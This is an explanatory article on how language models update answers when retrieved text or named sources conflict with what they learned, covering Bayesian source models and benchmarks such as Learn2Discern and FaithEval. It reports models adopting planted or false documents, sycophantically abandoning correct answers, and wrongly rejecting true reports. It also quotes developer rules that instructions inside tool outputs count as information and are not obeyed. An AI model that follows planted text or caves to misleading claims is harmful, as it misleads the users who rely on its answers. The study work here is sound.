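# How language models weigh evidence strength and source credibility

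## Evidence, sources and updating: the basic ideas

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting one small piece, or token, at a time. Chatbots and search assistants run on such models, and many now read web pages, files and messages before they answer. Some of that material is accurate and well sourced, some is outdated or mistaken, and some was planted by people who want the model to give a particular false answer. Ideally, accurate and well-sourced material would change a model's answer a lot, and the rest would barely change it. Researchers can measure whether this happens using a few ideas from probability theory and the study of testimony.

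### Memory and context

Training sets the billions of adjustable numbers (parameters) inside a model, and many facts end up stored in them. Given the words "The capital of Hungary is", a model will probably continue with "Budapest", even without a document to consult. *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, a survey by Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), distinguishes this parametric knowledge from contextual knowledge, which is whatever is in the prompt, including the user's words, the earlier conversation and any documents fetched by a search. Parametric knowledge stays fixed once training ends. Every model therefore has a training cutoff, the date after which its training data contain little or nothing, and information about later events can reach the model only through the prompt.

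The usual way of getting them there is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, introduced under that name. It has three steps:

1. Search. A retriever turns the question into a list of numbers, compares it with similar lists for every passage in a collection, and picks the closest matches.
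2. Insert. The system joins the passages it found to the question.
3. Answer. The language model writes its answer from the combined text.

The original system searched a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia, split into 21 million chunks. Lewis and colleagues showed that replacing this collection with a newer one could bring the system's answers up to date. The system weighted each passage by a learned measure of how well it matched the question, with no separate term for who had written it. That omission hardly mattered while every passage came from Wikipedia, but it matters a good deal when a system searches the open web.

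A knowledge conflict is a contradiction between a supplied text and what the model learned in training, or between two supplied texts. For the second kind, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, took questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer and collected real web pages that argue for yes and for no. (Xu and colleagues count a third kind, inside the training data themselves, which shows up as different answers to differently worded versions of one question.)

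According to the survey, text conflicts with a model's training mainly because the world has changed since training or because the text is misinformation. The model should rely on the text in the first case and on its training in the second. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives a football example of the first. Argentina's men were world champions from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final, so a model with older training data needs the prompt to identify the current champions. The paper also tests models on prompts that begin "The capital of Poland is London", where a user who wants the truth needs the model to ignore the prompt's claim. Both prompts simply state something that contradicts the model's memory, so a model that always favours the same source will get one of them wrong. The right source also depends on the task. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze)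 questions the assumption in much earlier work that a task should always rely on the supplied passage. Someone who wants a summary of a mistaken article wants it to include the mistake, unlike someone who asks for the facts.

### Prior answers, posterior answers and "belief"

To see whether evidence has affected a model, a tester has to compare the model's answers before and after it sees the evidence. The prior answer is the model's first answer and its confidence in it, the posterior answer is its later answer and confidence, and the update is the change from one to the other. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, ask a model a question with a numerical answer, such as what percentage of Americans thought of God as a judge in 1973. They then tell the model that a named news site gives some figure (the true one multiplied by a third,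 a half, one, two or three) and ask again. The size of the update is the distance between the model's two numbers.

Skipping the first step can be badly misleading. Fouilhé and colleagues found that several smaller models seemed to follow the prompt over their own memory when it named the wrong author for a book. But without the false statement, those models could not name the right author for any book in the set, so they had no remembered answer for the prompt to override.

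In this literature, "belief" is shorthand for the answers and probabilities that a model gives. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, measure it in three ways: they ask the model to state its confidence as a number, read off the probability it assigned to the tokens of its answer, or ask the question many times and check how consistent the answers are. When they gave two older OpenAI models stronger evidence for an answer (such as a reputable source instead of an anonymous post, or a controlled experiment instead of a witness), confidence rose when measured by the model's stated number or by repeated sampling, but token probability did not reliably rise. Anyone who claims that a model "believes" its sources should therefore state how they measured belief. Kim and colleagues add that their results don't settle whether language models have beliefs, and the tests don't depend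 on the answer.

Asking a model what it finds persuasive is a poor way to predict which evidence its answers will follow. Wan and colleagues found little correlation between how convincing a model rated a paragraph and how often its answer agreed with that paragraph rather than a conflicting one.

### How far an answer should move

Probability theory has a standard rule for this, named after the eighteenth-century mathematician Thomas Bayes. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

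posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Evidence strength here means the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

If a model's prior probability of "yes" on a yes/no question is 20%, the prior odds are 0.20/0.80 = 0.25. Now a source says yes, and this source is right 90% of the time, whichever answer is true. It says yes with probability 0.9 if the true answer is yes and 0.1 if the true answer is no, a ratio of 9. The posterior odds are 0.25 × 9 = 2.25, which is a probability of 2.25/3.25, or 69%. A source that is right 60% of the time has a ratio of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, which raises the probability from 20% to only 27%.

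| How often the source is right | Likelihood ratio of its "yes" | From a prior of 20% | From a prior of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 69% | 97% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 27% | 86% |
| 50% | 1 | 20% | 80% |
| 30% | 0.43 | 10% | 63% |

The lower rows show that a source that does no better than a coin flip should leave the answer unchanged, and one that is usually wrong should push it away from what the source says. A source can also be right 90% of the time without providing any evidence. If the correct answer is yes for nine in ten questions, a source that always says yes will be right 90% of the time, but its yes has a ratio of exactly 1 because it would have said yes whatever the correct answer was.

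Real models get some of this roughly right. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, gave models documents that disagreed with their first answers and found that the more probable the first answer had been, the less often the models switched to the document's answer, as prior odds would require. Models do worse when a text has no bearing on the question, so that its likelihood ratio is 1 and nothing should change. When Kim and colleagues swapped in evidence from a different science question, the average confidence that GPT-3.5-turbo stated in its answers fell from 85% to 71%. Fouilhé and colleagues put a paragraph about plant cells between a false statement about a capital city and the question. This raised the share of false answers from 29% to 93% in one Pythia model but lowered it in some other model families. Rewording the question changed how often a model gave its memorised answer by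 up to 95 percentage points (80 in their abstract). Swings this large make it hard to treat the result of any single test prompt as a measure of how a model weighs evidence.

Bayes' rule specifies how to combine probabilities but not where they come from, which is one reason researchers hold models to competing standards.

### Strength and credibility

Source credibility is how much a source's reports deserve belief, judged by its record, expertise and motives. It doesn't always match the strength of the evidence the source provides. A mathematical proof on an anonymous web page is strong evidence for anyone who can check the steps, while a vague aside from a distinguished chemist may be very weak evidence. A source can also do well on one criterion of credibility and poorly on another, as when the person who knows most about a drug works for the company that sells it.

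Hahn, Harris and Corner, in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, point out that traditional accounts of good argument do not account for the reliability of the source, whereas a Bayesian account can. The role of reliability is clearest in a bare report, a claim that comes with no data or reasoning, because the likelihood ratio then depends entirely on the source's credibility. The ratios of 9 and 1.5 above came only from how often each source is right. When a text includes data or reasoning, credibility still matters, since someone could have invented the data, but it is one input among several.

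A report is weaker evidence when its source is in doubt, and the same arithmetic can be used to work out how much weaker. Suppose a page carries the name of the 90% source, there is one chance in four that the name is genuine, and otherwise the writer is guessing. The page is then right with probability 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.6, and its ratio drops from 9 to 1.5, so an impressive name adds very little if anyone could have typed it.

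A claim can also change how credible its source seems. If that page makes a claim with a prior of 20%, the claim is a reason to doubt that the name is genuine, because a genuine 90% source would make it only 26% of the time, while a guesser would make it half the time. The chance that the name is genuine falls from 25% to about 15%. Some distrust of a source with surprising news is therefore rational, and a tester can't count every small update as stubbornness. How to model this is still debated. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2021), in *Formal models of source reliability*, compare the prominent proposals, all Bayesian, and find that they differ subtly in their assumptions and resulting behaviour.

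### Two opposite errors

A model can accept bad evidence and abandon a correct prior answer for a false one, an error Wu and colleagues call context bias. Search chatbots did this when they repeated a false article about hot-dog eating. The opposite error, which they call prior bias, is to reject good evidence and keep a false prior answer when the correct one is in the prompt. One chatbot did this when it denied the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, after it had happened.

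Their test covers both, using 1,294 questions on subjects from drug doses to Olympic records, with documents that give either the right answer or an altered one. In 2024, GPT-4o gave the document's wrong answer 61% of the time when its own prior answer was right, but kept its own wrong answer only 4% of the time when the document was right. The models tested are long out of date, but GPT-5.2 still made the first error in an experiment summarised in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026). Its accuracy on tasks that call for trained knowledge fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when a highly plausible text contradicted that knowledge. The second error appears more readily when the supplied evidence is mixed. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* reports tests in which models accepted coherent evidence against their memory, but leaned strongly towards memory when part of the evidence agreed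 with it.

A model can err by accepting a false document or by rejecting a correct one, and reducing one error can increase the other. Suppose a model reads 100 documents that contradict its prior answers, 50 correct and 50 false, and adopts 90% of each kind. It accepts 45 false documents and rejects 5 correct ones, for a total of 50 errors. A developer then adds a warning that documents may be unreliable, and adoption drops to 40% for both kinds. The model now accepts only 20 false documents but rejects 30 correct ones, so the total is still 50. A test made up entirely of false documents would show a large improvement, and, as Wu and colleagues note, a model could get a perfect score on such a test by ignoring every document. If 80 of the 100 documents were correct, as they might be with a decent search engine, the warning would raise the number of errors from 26 to 56.

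The warning in this example produces blanket scepticism, with smaller updates for good and bad evidence alike. Reducing both errors together requires discernment, meaning larger updates for good evidence than for bad. Existing remedies don't reliably achieve this. *Seeing through the Conflict* (2026) describes current methods as still favouring either the context or the model's memory. Wu and colleagues' remedy has the model answer both with and without the document, compares the probability it assigned to each answer at the time, and keeps the more probable one. Overall accuracy rose in all three models they tested, but the rate at which the models kept their own wrong answers also rose moderately.

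## Choosing a standard for how far a model should move

A test of updating needs a right answer to score against, and the possible standards give different answers. If a model gives a claim a probability of 1%, and a search then returns a page from a middling news site that asserts it, a Bayesian observer would raise the probability to about 4%, on the assumptions worked through below. Some researchers only check that a model moves further for a good site than for a bad one, without specifying a number. Others want answers faithful to the supplied text, so by their standard the model should repeat the page's claim. A vigilant reader would notice that the claim is odd and the site unremarkable, and would look for a second source before reaching a conclusion.

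Each of these standards is sensible for some tasks, and a model can do well by one and badly by another on the same prompt.

### A Bayesian observer with a model of the source

In practice nobody knows exactly how accurate a source is. Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian networks and the problem of unreliable instruments*, worked out how to update without knowing this, using scientific instruments as their example. They assume that a source is either reliable or unreliable. A reliable source asserts a claim if and only if the claim is true. An unreliable source asserts the claim with some fixed probability *a*, whether or not it is true. Let *h* be the prior probability of the claim and ρ the probability that the source is reliable.

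If the claim is true, a reliable source is certain to assert it and an unreliable one does so with probability *a*, so the report has probability ρ + (1−ρ)*a*. If the claim is false, only an unreliable source would assert it, and the probability is (1−ρ)*a*. Bayes' rule then gives

posterior = h(ρ + (1−ρ)a) / (hρ + (1−ρ)a)

The same report changes how much the source deserves trust. The chance that the source is reliable and makes the report is *h*ρ, since a reliable source makes it only if the claim is true. Therefore

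new trust = hρ / (hρ + (1−ρ)a)

With ρ = 0.6 and *a* = 0.5, the report has probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false, so the likelihood ratio is 4 for any prior.

| Prior of the claim | Posterior | Trust in the source (0.60 before) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

A surprising report counts against its source, as with the page that carried a doubtful name. Rearranging the second formula shows that trust in the source falls exactly when *h* is smaller than *a*, that is, when the claim is less likely to be true than an unreliable source is to assert it. Merdes and colleagues describe someone who sees a remote acquaintance on social media endorse the claim that vaccines cause autism. She should trust the acquaintance less as a source and, if she had thought him highly reliable, also consider the claim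 somewhat more likely than before.

A claim's improbability alone isn't a reason to trust its source less, though. McGrew (2025), in *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability*, gives the example of a fair lottery, where each result is improbable only because it is so specific. With 1,000 tickets, *h* is 0.001, but an unreliable witness who names a ticket at random also has a 0.001 chance of naming that one. Trust stays at 0.6, and the claim's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.6. Many test questions ask for a percentage or a date, and a low prior for one exact figure isn't by itself a reason to distrust the source.

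The value of *a* matters most for planted text. A page written to promote a claim is certain to assert it, so *a* is 1 and the ratio drops from 4 to 2.5. Even 2.5 may be too high. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objects to modelling unreliable sources as random and treats them as systematically biased. If unreliable pages assert only falsehoods, the report has probability 0.6 when the claim is true and 0.4 when it is false, a ratio of 1.5. With ρ below one half, the report would be evidence against the claim, which cannot happen in the original model because the ratio there never falls below 1.

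A second report helps, usually more if it comes from an independent source. In the 0.01 case, a second source of the same kind raises the claim to 0.14 and restores trust in the first source from 0.03 to 0.10. A new reading from the same source raises the claim only to 0.07, and a copy of the first article adds nothing. Bovens and Hartmann show that a second reading from the same source can help more than a new source when ρ and *a* are both low. If both are 0.2, two readings from one source have a combined ratio of about 7, compared with 5 for two separate sources, because a source that makes the same unlikely assertion twice probably isn't guessing.

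The Bayesian answer depends on the assumed model of the source. The main alternative to Bovens and Hartmann's model that Merdes and colleagues consider is Erik Olsson's, which allows every degree of reliability from always right to always wrong. The two can agree exactly on a single report, since an average reliability of 0.8 in Olsson's model also gives a ratio of 4. They diverge once a source contradicts itself. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, a source that has given both answers cannot be the reliable type, so trust in it drops to zero and the claim's probability returns to its prior, whereas in Olsson's the source might still be right most of the time. A tester who reports a language model's distance from "the Bayesian answer" should therefore state which source model produced that answer.

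This standard specifies how far a model should move as well as in which direction, so testers can use it to detect both overreaction and underreaction. It also doesn't penalize a model for bad luck, since even a perfect reasoner will sometimes be wrong when relying on a source that is right 90% of the time. It works best where the tester controls the probabilities, as with coins, urns and sources of stated reliability.

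*Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses coin tosses to show that comparing models with a Bayesian observer can reveal errors that a test of their current answers would miss. A Bayesian observer who starts with no preference and sees *k* heads in *n* tosses predicts heads with probability (*k*+1)/(*n*+2). One head in two tosses and twenty in forty both give 0.5, but one more head should raise the estimate to 0.6 after two tosses and only to 0.51 after forty. The researchers measured how much weight a model gave its existing estimate, expressed as a number of new tosses. For a Bayesian observer, 64 past tosses carry the weight of 64 new ones, whether the prompt lists them or gives only the totals. Across nine models, the weight ranged from 20 to 53 for lists and from 9 to 151 for totals. Writing out the counts in a reasoning step first brought it to between 58 and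 67 in both formats.

### Rules of order

Nobody can give a defensible ρ for most real websites. But people who disagree about the numbers can still agree that, other things equal, a language model should move further for a more reliable source. In the model above, the likelihood ratio rises with ρ for any fixed *a*, so anyone who accepts any version of that model has to accept this ordering too. The ordering is one of the three axioms behind Ashkinaze and colleagues' test of named news sites. Most of the 299 American users they surveyed endorsed all three.

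*What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) describes a test that doesn't require a correct answer. Two sources contradict each other, and one has a better record of past reports. The researchers swap the records, keep everything else the same, and measure how often the model's choice changes with them. GPT-6 Sol's choices reversed completely. Qwen3.8-27B's didn't change at all, although it identified the source with the better record 99.5% of the time when asked directly. Because the model has to choose one source, even a complete reversal doesn't show how much its confidence changed.

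An ordering suits comparisons between real outlets, because raters can rank them without knowing any likelihood ratios. But it is easy to satisfy. A model that moves 50 points for a gossip site and 51 for a national statistics office gets the order right, and a model that trusts both far too much can too. The comparison also has to start from the same probability for each source. A source with a likelihood ratio of 4 moves a claim from 90% to 97%, a change of 7 points, while a source with a ratio of 1.5 moves a different claim from 50% to 60%, a change of 10 points. Pooling the two would wrongly suggest that the model preferred the weaker source.

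### Faithfulness to the supplied text

Much work on RAG starts from a different idea of the right answer, which is that the model should answer from the supplied text whatever the text claims. A common test is FaithEval, a benchmark that Ming and colleagues released in 2024. *aiXamine* (2025), which describes a wider set of safety tests that includes it, puts its size at 4,992 pairs of a question and a context. They cover these cases:

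- The context is relevant but lacks the detail needed, and the correct response is "unknown". *Thomson* (2026) gives an example with figures for solo driving in 2009 but for carpooling only in 2015, followed by a question about which group was larger in 2009.
- Documents in the context support different answers, and the correct response is to report the conflict.
- The context contradicts common sense or world knowledge, and the correct response is the context's answer.

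*HalluLens* (2025) reports that models have particular trouble with contexts that contradict world knowledge, and often fall back on what is commonly known. Under a Bayesian standard, many of those failures would count as correct.

*GRACE* (2026) evaluates each step of a model's reasoning for faithfulness to the text. Every claim in a step must be directly supported by the text or follow from it by valid deduction. If a model corrects a mistake in the text from memory, that step counts as unfaithful, even when the correction is right.

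Faithfulness to a text, even a mistaken one, suits a lawyer who asks what a contract provides or a reader who wants a summary of an article, though it sounds perverse for someone who wants the truth. A company's internal records may be the only place where the information exists, and the model's memory is no basis for overruling them. Faithfulness is also comparatively easy to check, since the checker needs only the text and the answer. *Thomson*, whose tests partly concern legal work, uses FaithEval's incomplete and inconsistent contexts but leaves out the ones that contradict world knowledge. That seems sensible, since lawyers have to notice gaps and contradictions in case files.

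*Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) has a test design worth borrowing under any standard. It pairs a context that contains the key information with a nearly identical one that lacks it, and a model has to answer from the first and abstain on the second. A model that always answers or always abstains therefore fails half of each pair. However, the definition of sufficient context places no condition on who wrote it, so a planted document that contains an answer would qualify.

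That omission is serious for open-web questions. A tester can avoid some of the confusion by asking either "What does this document give as the capital?" or "What is the capital?", since the right answers may differ. When the user's purpose is unclear, the best response is probably to give the document's claim and add that it looks false. According to *HalluLens*, FaithEval scores a response by whether it includes the expected answer, so such a response might well pass.

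### Vigilance towards speaker and content

Epistemic vigilance is a term from cognitive science for the checks people make before they believe what others tell them. According to Zhang and colleagues, Sperber and colleagues (2010) argue that people actively assess whether both the information and its source deserve trust. This means asking whether the speaker is in a position to know and has any reason to mislead, whether the claim fits with everything else one knows, and whether the reasoning behind it is sound.

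The formula for an unreliable source already combines these two checks, with ρ for the speaker and *h* for the content. For a model that can act, vigilance adds the step of looking for more information when either check raises a doubt. This makes it a natural standard for research agents and search products, which can open another page. Each check can also catch falsehoods that the other misses. A false story posted from a respected newspaper's hacked account may pass the check on the speaker but still look wrong on content, while a plausible invented statistic passes on content and only its source makes it suspect.

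The content check is weak where the model's own memory is out of date. If something surprising happened after the training cutoff, a model may give the true report a prior of 0.01, reject it, and treat the outlet that carried it as unreliable. With the values used above, four independent outlets would have to report the claim to raise its probability to 0.72, so a model can recover from a bad prior this way only if it keeps searching past the first page. Starting with a higher prior for anything that could have changed since training would help.

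Vigilance is also hard to score because doubts about every page a model opens may only reflect blanket scepticism. Some of the trustworthy pages in the test set should therefore contain surprising news.

### What developers ask for

Two large developers have published rules on how their models should treat material from tools and the web. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. It groups tool results, documents and search results as "conversational inputs" and leaves Claude to judge them. Anthropic writes that Claude might reasonably trust the output of a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, and should show "appropriate skepticism toward content from low-quality or unreliable websites". This guidance asks Claude to trust some sources more than others and to watch for problems, but doesn't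 give numbers for how much to trust each source.

Claude should treat instructions in an input as information. For example, if a user shares an email that tells the reader to do something, Claude should not simply do it, but should take into account that the email contains the instruction.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025 version) ranks instructions by authority, from its own fixed rules down through system messages, developers and users. Tool outputs, quoted text and text marked as untrusted have no authority, so the model should ignore any instructions inside them unless someone higher up has delegated authority to them. An early version, quoted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, described such instructions as information, in nearly the same words as Anthropic. OpenAI says its production models do not yet fully reflect the document.

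Authority over what a model does is separate from credibility about facts. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes its ranking of authority as a framework for deciding which instructions apply. A user with considerable authority can be wrong about the temperature, while a thermometer reading from a tool may be excellent evidence despite having no authority. A model could pass every test of resistance to hidden instructions and still treat any false figures it finds on the same pages as true, so testers need to measure how it handles authority and credibility separately.

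### Why "X says so" is weaker than seeing X say it

Anthropic also tells Claude to be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic. The same caution applies to any attribution. A model that fetches a newspaper's page through a dependable tool has the newspaper's own report, which may still be wrong. If a user or another website says what the newspaper reported, they may also have misquoted the report or made it up.

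Merdes and colleagues similarly distinguish a doctor who tells a patient that he has a disease from a doctor who passes on a blood test result that points to it. In the second case, the concern is whether she passed on the evidence faithfully. Bovens and Hartmann's full model can represent this because it places an intermediate fact, here that X said it, between the claim and the report.

Suppose someone reports that X, the source from the table, asserted a claim. X asserts a claim with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false. The go-between has the same values as X: a 0.6 chance of being reliable, and otherwise an even chance of making the attribution whether or not X asserted the claim. The attribution then has probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68 if the claim is true and 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.32 if it is false. The ratio of these probabilities is about 2.1, compared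 with 4 for X's own report, so a claim with a prior of 0.5 rises to 0.68 instead of 0.80. Even if X never made a mistake, the ratio through this go-between could not exceed 4.

This affects how to read tests that tell a model what a source said, as Ashkinaze and colleagues' prompts do. A small update for an excellent news site may partly reflect reasonable doubt about the attribution, so the full Bayesian figure for that site is too strict a standard. The model should still update more for better sources. When both pass through the same go-between, a source that is right 90% of the time has a likelihood ratio of about 2.8 instead of 9, and one that is right 60% of the time has a ratio of about 1.3 instead of 1.5. Doubt about the attribution can't explain why a model treats good and bad sites alike, unless the model gives the attribution no credence at all. Experiments that vary the hearsay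 belong with the tests of stated reliability.

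## Testing one named source against the model's own answer

The most direct way to test whether a source's name affects a model's answer is to attach the name to a claim and compare the model's answers before and after it sees the claim. To separate the effect of the source from that of the claim, a tester has to vary each while holding the other fixed. Good outlets mostly publish accurate figures, so if claims were left with their usual sources, a model that ignored names and judged only whether a figure sounded plausible would still seem to favour good outlets.

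In ClashEval (2024), Wu and colleagues altered the figures in documents by amounts ranging from slight to absurd. Models adopted a false figure less often the further it was from the truth. The study did not vary who supplied the document. Learn2Discern, a test Ashkinaze and colleagues published in July 2026, varies both the source and how far the figure is from the truth.

### How Learn2Discern works

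The test set has 4,248 questions with numerical answers. Some come from existing quiz collections and some from real search queries. The researchers generated the rest from World Bank country statistics and a long-running survey of American opinion, because a model is unlikely to have memorised figures such as the number of pupils per teacher in Haiti in 1984. The claimed answers range from a third of the true answer to three times it, and the prompt attributes each to one of 132 news sites.

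Each site has a reliability score that combines ratings from several organisations. The researchers chose 22 sites for each combination of high or low reliability and high, medium or low popularity, to separate the effects of reliability and popularity. They ran about 670,000 trials on 13 models, from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-5.

Three axioms define good behaviour, and each has its own score:

- Source discernment: a model should update more for a more reliable source. The score is the rank correlation between the size of the update and the site's reliability.
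- Truth discernment: a model should update more when the claim would bring it closer to the truth. The score is the rank correlation between the size of the update and the "improvement", meaning the prior answer's distance from the truth minus the claim's distance from the truth.
- Correct defence: a model should keep a correct prior answer when a source contradicts it. The score is the share of such cases in which the number stays the same.

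A rank correlation compares two orderings of the same trials. It is 1 if they match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. In an invented example, the true number of pupils per teacher is 60 and a model's prior answer is 45. Four sites then supply figures.

| Site's reliability | Claim | Posterior answer | Update | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 30 | 40 | 5 | 15 − 30 = −15 |
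| 0.8 | 60 | 55 | 10 | 15 − 0 = 15 |
| 0.5 | 120 | 65 | 20 | 15 − 60 = −45 |
| 0.3 | 20 | 43 | 2 | 15 − 40 = −25 |

With 1 as the lowest rank, the reliabilities in the table rank 4, 3, 2, 1 and the updates rank 2, 3, 4, 1. The squared differences between these ranks add up to 8. For four trials, the correlation is 1 minus 6 times this sum divided by 60, so source discernment is 0.2. The improvements rank 3, 4, 1, 2. Their squared differences from the update ranks add up to 12, so truth discernment is −0.2. Correct defence doesn't apply because the prior answer was wrong.

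This model behaved better than its scores suggest. It moved two thirds of the way to the correct figure, a third of the way to 30, about a quarter of the way to 120 and hardly at all toward 20. If the scores used these fractions, both scores would be 0.8. The claim of 120 produced the largest update mainly because it was so far from the model's own answer.

Ashkinaze and colleagues score models on the raw distance they move, which biases truth discernment downwards. A model that always moved a third of the way to any claim would move furthest for the wildest claims, so its score would tend to be negative. They treat zero as chance, but a model that can't tell good claims from bad ones would tend to score below zero. They do use the fraction of the distance moved, which they call a trust weight, to simulate ideal models. Source discernment doesn't have this bias, because the sites and the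 claims vary independently. Differences in distance and in units only add noise, which pulls the correlation towards zero.

### What the models did

The correlation between how much the model updated its answer and the source's reliability was about 0.03 overall. For the source's popularity it was 0.07, so popularity had slightly more influence than reliability, though neither had much.

| Model | Source discernment | Further for the better site | Truth discernment | Correct defence |
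|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.03 | 51% | −0.25 | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 52% | 0.08 | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.04 | 52% | 0.09 | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 0.03 | 51% | 0.22 | 92% |

The second column of figures comes from pairs of trials in which two sites made the same claim about the same question. It gives the share of pairs in which the model moved further for the more reliable site, with ties counted as half. This comparison removes the noise from distance and units, but the share is still barely above the 50% expected by chance. Ties could hide a stronger preference in the remaining pairs. If nine pairs in ten were ties and the model favoured the more reliable site in 70% of the rest, the figure would be 52%. Even then, the site's name would have made no difference in nine pairs out of ten.

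Newer models did better on truth discernment and correct defence in all four comparisons between model generations, and larger models did better in three of four. Source discernment showed no such trend. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 beat their "mini" versions on it by less than 0.03, and GPT-5 did no better than GPT-5-mini and worse than GPT-4o. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that better reasoning helps a model check a claim against what it already knows, but judging a site takes specific knowledge about that site, which training may not supply.

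Models also made the best use of claims on the question sets they already answered well. Across 65 combinations of model and question set, accuracy before the claim correlated at 0.58 with the ratio of good updates to bad ones. This is discouraging for the use of web search to fill gaps in a model's knowledge.

### Misjudging a site, or ignoring the judgement

A model could score badly on source discernment because it misjudges the sites, or because it judges them well but doesn't use those judgements in its answer. To separate these explanations, Ashkinaze and colleagues had models rate each site from 0 to 1 before answering again. The ratings correlated with the reference scores at 0.41, so the models had some ability to tell good sites from bad ones. They also summarise studies by Yang and Menczer and by Pratelli and colleagues as finding that models can moderately reproduce human ratings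 of news sites.

The models made only partial use of their own ratings of the sites. In these trials, their updates had a correlation of 0.46 with those ratings and 0.089 with the reference scores. The researchers conclude that models both misjudge sites and fail to apply their judgements.

The 0.46 may overstate how much the site's name affects the models' updates, because the models wrote the rating after seeing the claim. An absurd figure in the claim could lower both the rating and the update, even if the site's name affected neither. If the name were the only link between the rating and the update, the update's correlation with the reference scores would be very roughly 0.41 × 0.46, or 0.19, about twice what the researchers found.

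This rating step, one of four prompts tested as remedies, improved source discernment. So did a "Bayesian" prompt, which told the model to treat its earlier answer as a prior and weigh the new evidence by the site's reliability, but models then updated too much in general and abandoned more correct answers. Asking for step-by-step reasoning improved two of the truth-related scores. The fourth prompt asked the model whether its original answer had been correct and told it to keep the answer if so. This improved correct defence, but blanket scepticism would too, so the gain is hard to interpret alone.

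The basic prompt only relays what a site supposedly said, so the models may have doubted the attribution. Ashkinaze and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini. One version of the prompt told the model that it had searched the web and verified that the site gave the figure, and another presented the claim as a search result. Source discernment stayed between 0.00 and 0.04, and the confidence intervals rule out anything much above 0.08. Models do discount hearsay in other settings. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) found that 13 of 15 model configurations moved their probabilities less for a fact introduced by "Someone said that" than for one introduced as something the model had learned. But that discount evidently doesn't explain the low source discernment for news sites.

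### Holding an answer that happens to be correct

The third axiom requires a model to keep a correct answer, but the model can't verify that the answer is correct. Suppose there are eleven possible answers, and a model gives 60% to one of them and spreads the other 40% evenly over the remaining ten. A source then names one of those ten. The source is right 90% of the time, and its mistakes fall evenly on the wrong answers. By Bayes' rule, the source's answer now has a probability of 79% and the model's original answer 13%, so the model should switch. If the source is wrong, that switch counts as a failure under the axiom.

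Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that an update should be judged by the support available when the model makes it, because good evidence sometimes points to a wrong answer. In the survey of users, 84% of the 299 participants agreed with correct defence, compared with 93% for truth discernment and 96% of the 144 whose answers counted for source discernment. These results don't settle how to judge an update, because the example participants read gave the true number of counties in New York State alongside the chatbot's answer. They were endorsing an outcome anyone would want, and nobody asked them how a chatbot could reach it without knowing the true number.

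The rate at which a model keeps correct answers is still useful when compared with the rate at which it keeps wrong ones. A model whose confidence tracks its accuracy will keep correct answers more often, even though it can't tell which individual answers are correct. In Learn2Discern, models kept a correct answer against a false claim 72% of the time. When their prior answer was wrong, they left it unchanged in about 32% of trials (20.1% of all trials out of the 63.5% that began with a wrong answer). This large gap makes the overall verdict of near-chance performance look too harsh for claims, though not for sources.

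It would be fairer to apply the axiom only where a model has good grounds for confidence, and consistent answers alone don't provide them. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly in all 30 attempts. Misleading context cut its accuracy on them to 33.8%. Answers held up better when the model also knew related facts. When other agents argued for a wrong answer, accuracy fell by 17.6 points on the questions where the model knew the surrounding facts best and by 28.8 points where it knew them worst. Related knowledge gives a model grounds for confidence before anyone tells it the truth. These experiments included only correct prior answers, so a tester would also need questions that the model answers wrongly but just as consistently, to see whether it gives up those answers more readily.

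### What a news rating implies about trivia

The reliability scores rate sites as news publishers. They may be a poor guide to how often a site is right about Angola's schools in 1984, since an unreliable newspaper can copy a World Bank figure as accurately as a reliable one. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that a source's credibility can depend on the subject, and they chose general news sites partly for this reason. No large set of ratings by subject exists.

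This makes it hard to decide how large the correlation should be. A model would score 1 only if it ordered all its updates by the site's reliability, regardless of the claim or its confidence in its prior answer. A Bayesian observer would take both into account and score well below 1. The right correlation for these questions is probably positive but may be small. Responding more to a site's popularity than to its reliability is still hard to justify, unless popularity predicts accuracy on trivia better than the reliability ratings do, which nobody has checked.

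### Newer models and plainer labels

No one appears to have repeated the test of named news sites on models later than GPT-5, which dates from August 2025. Shapira and colleagues ran a related experiment on GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly and added a sentence supporting the wrong option that another model found most plausible. The sentence attributed that option to the user, an acquaintance, an expert, a reference work or several independent sources. In another version, a lookup tool that the model had called returned the wrong option.

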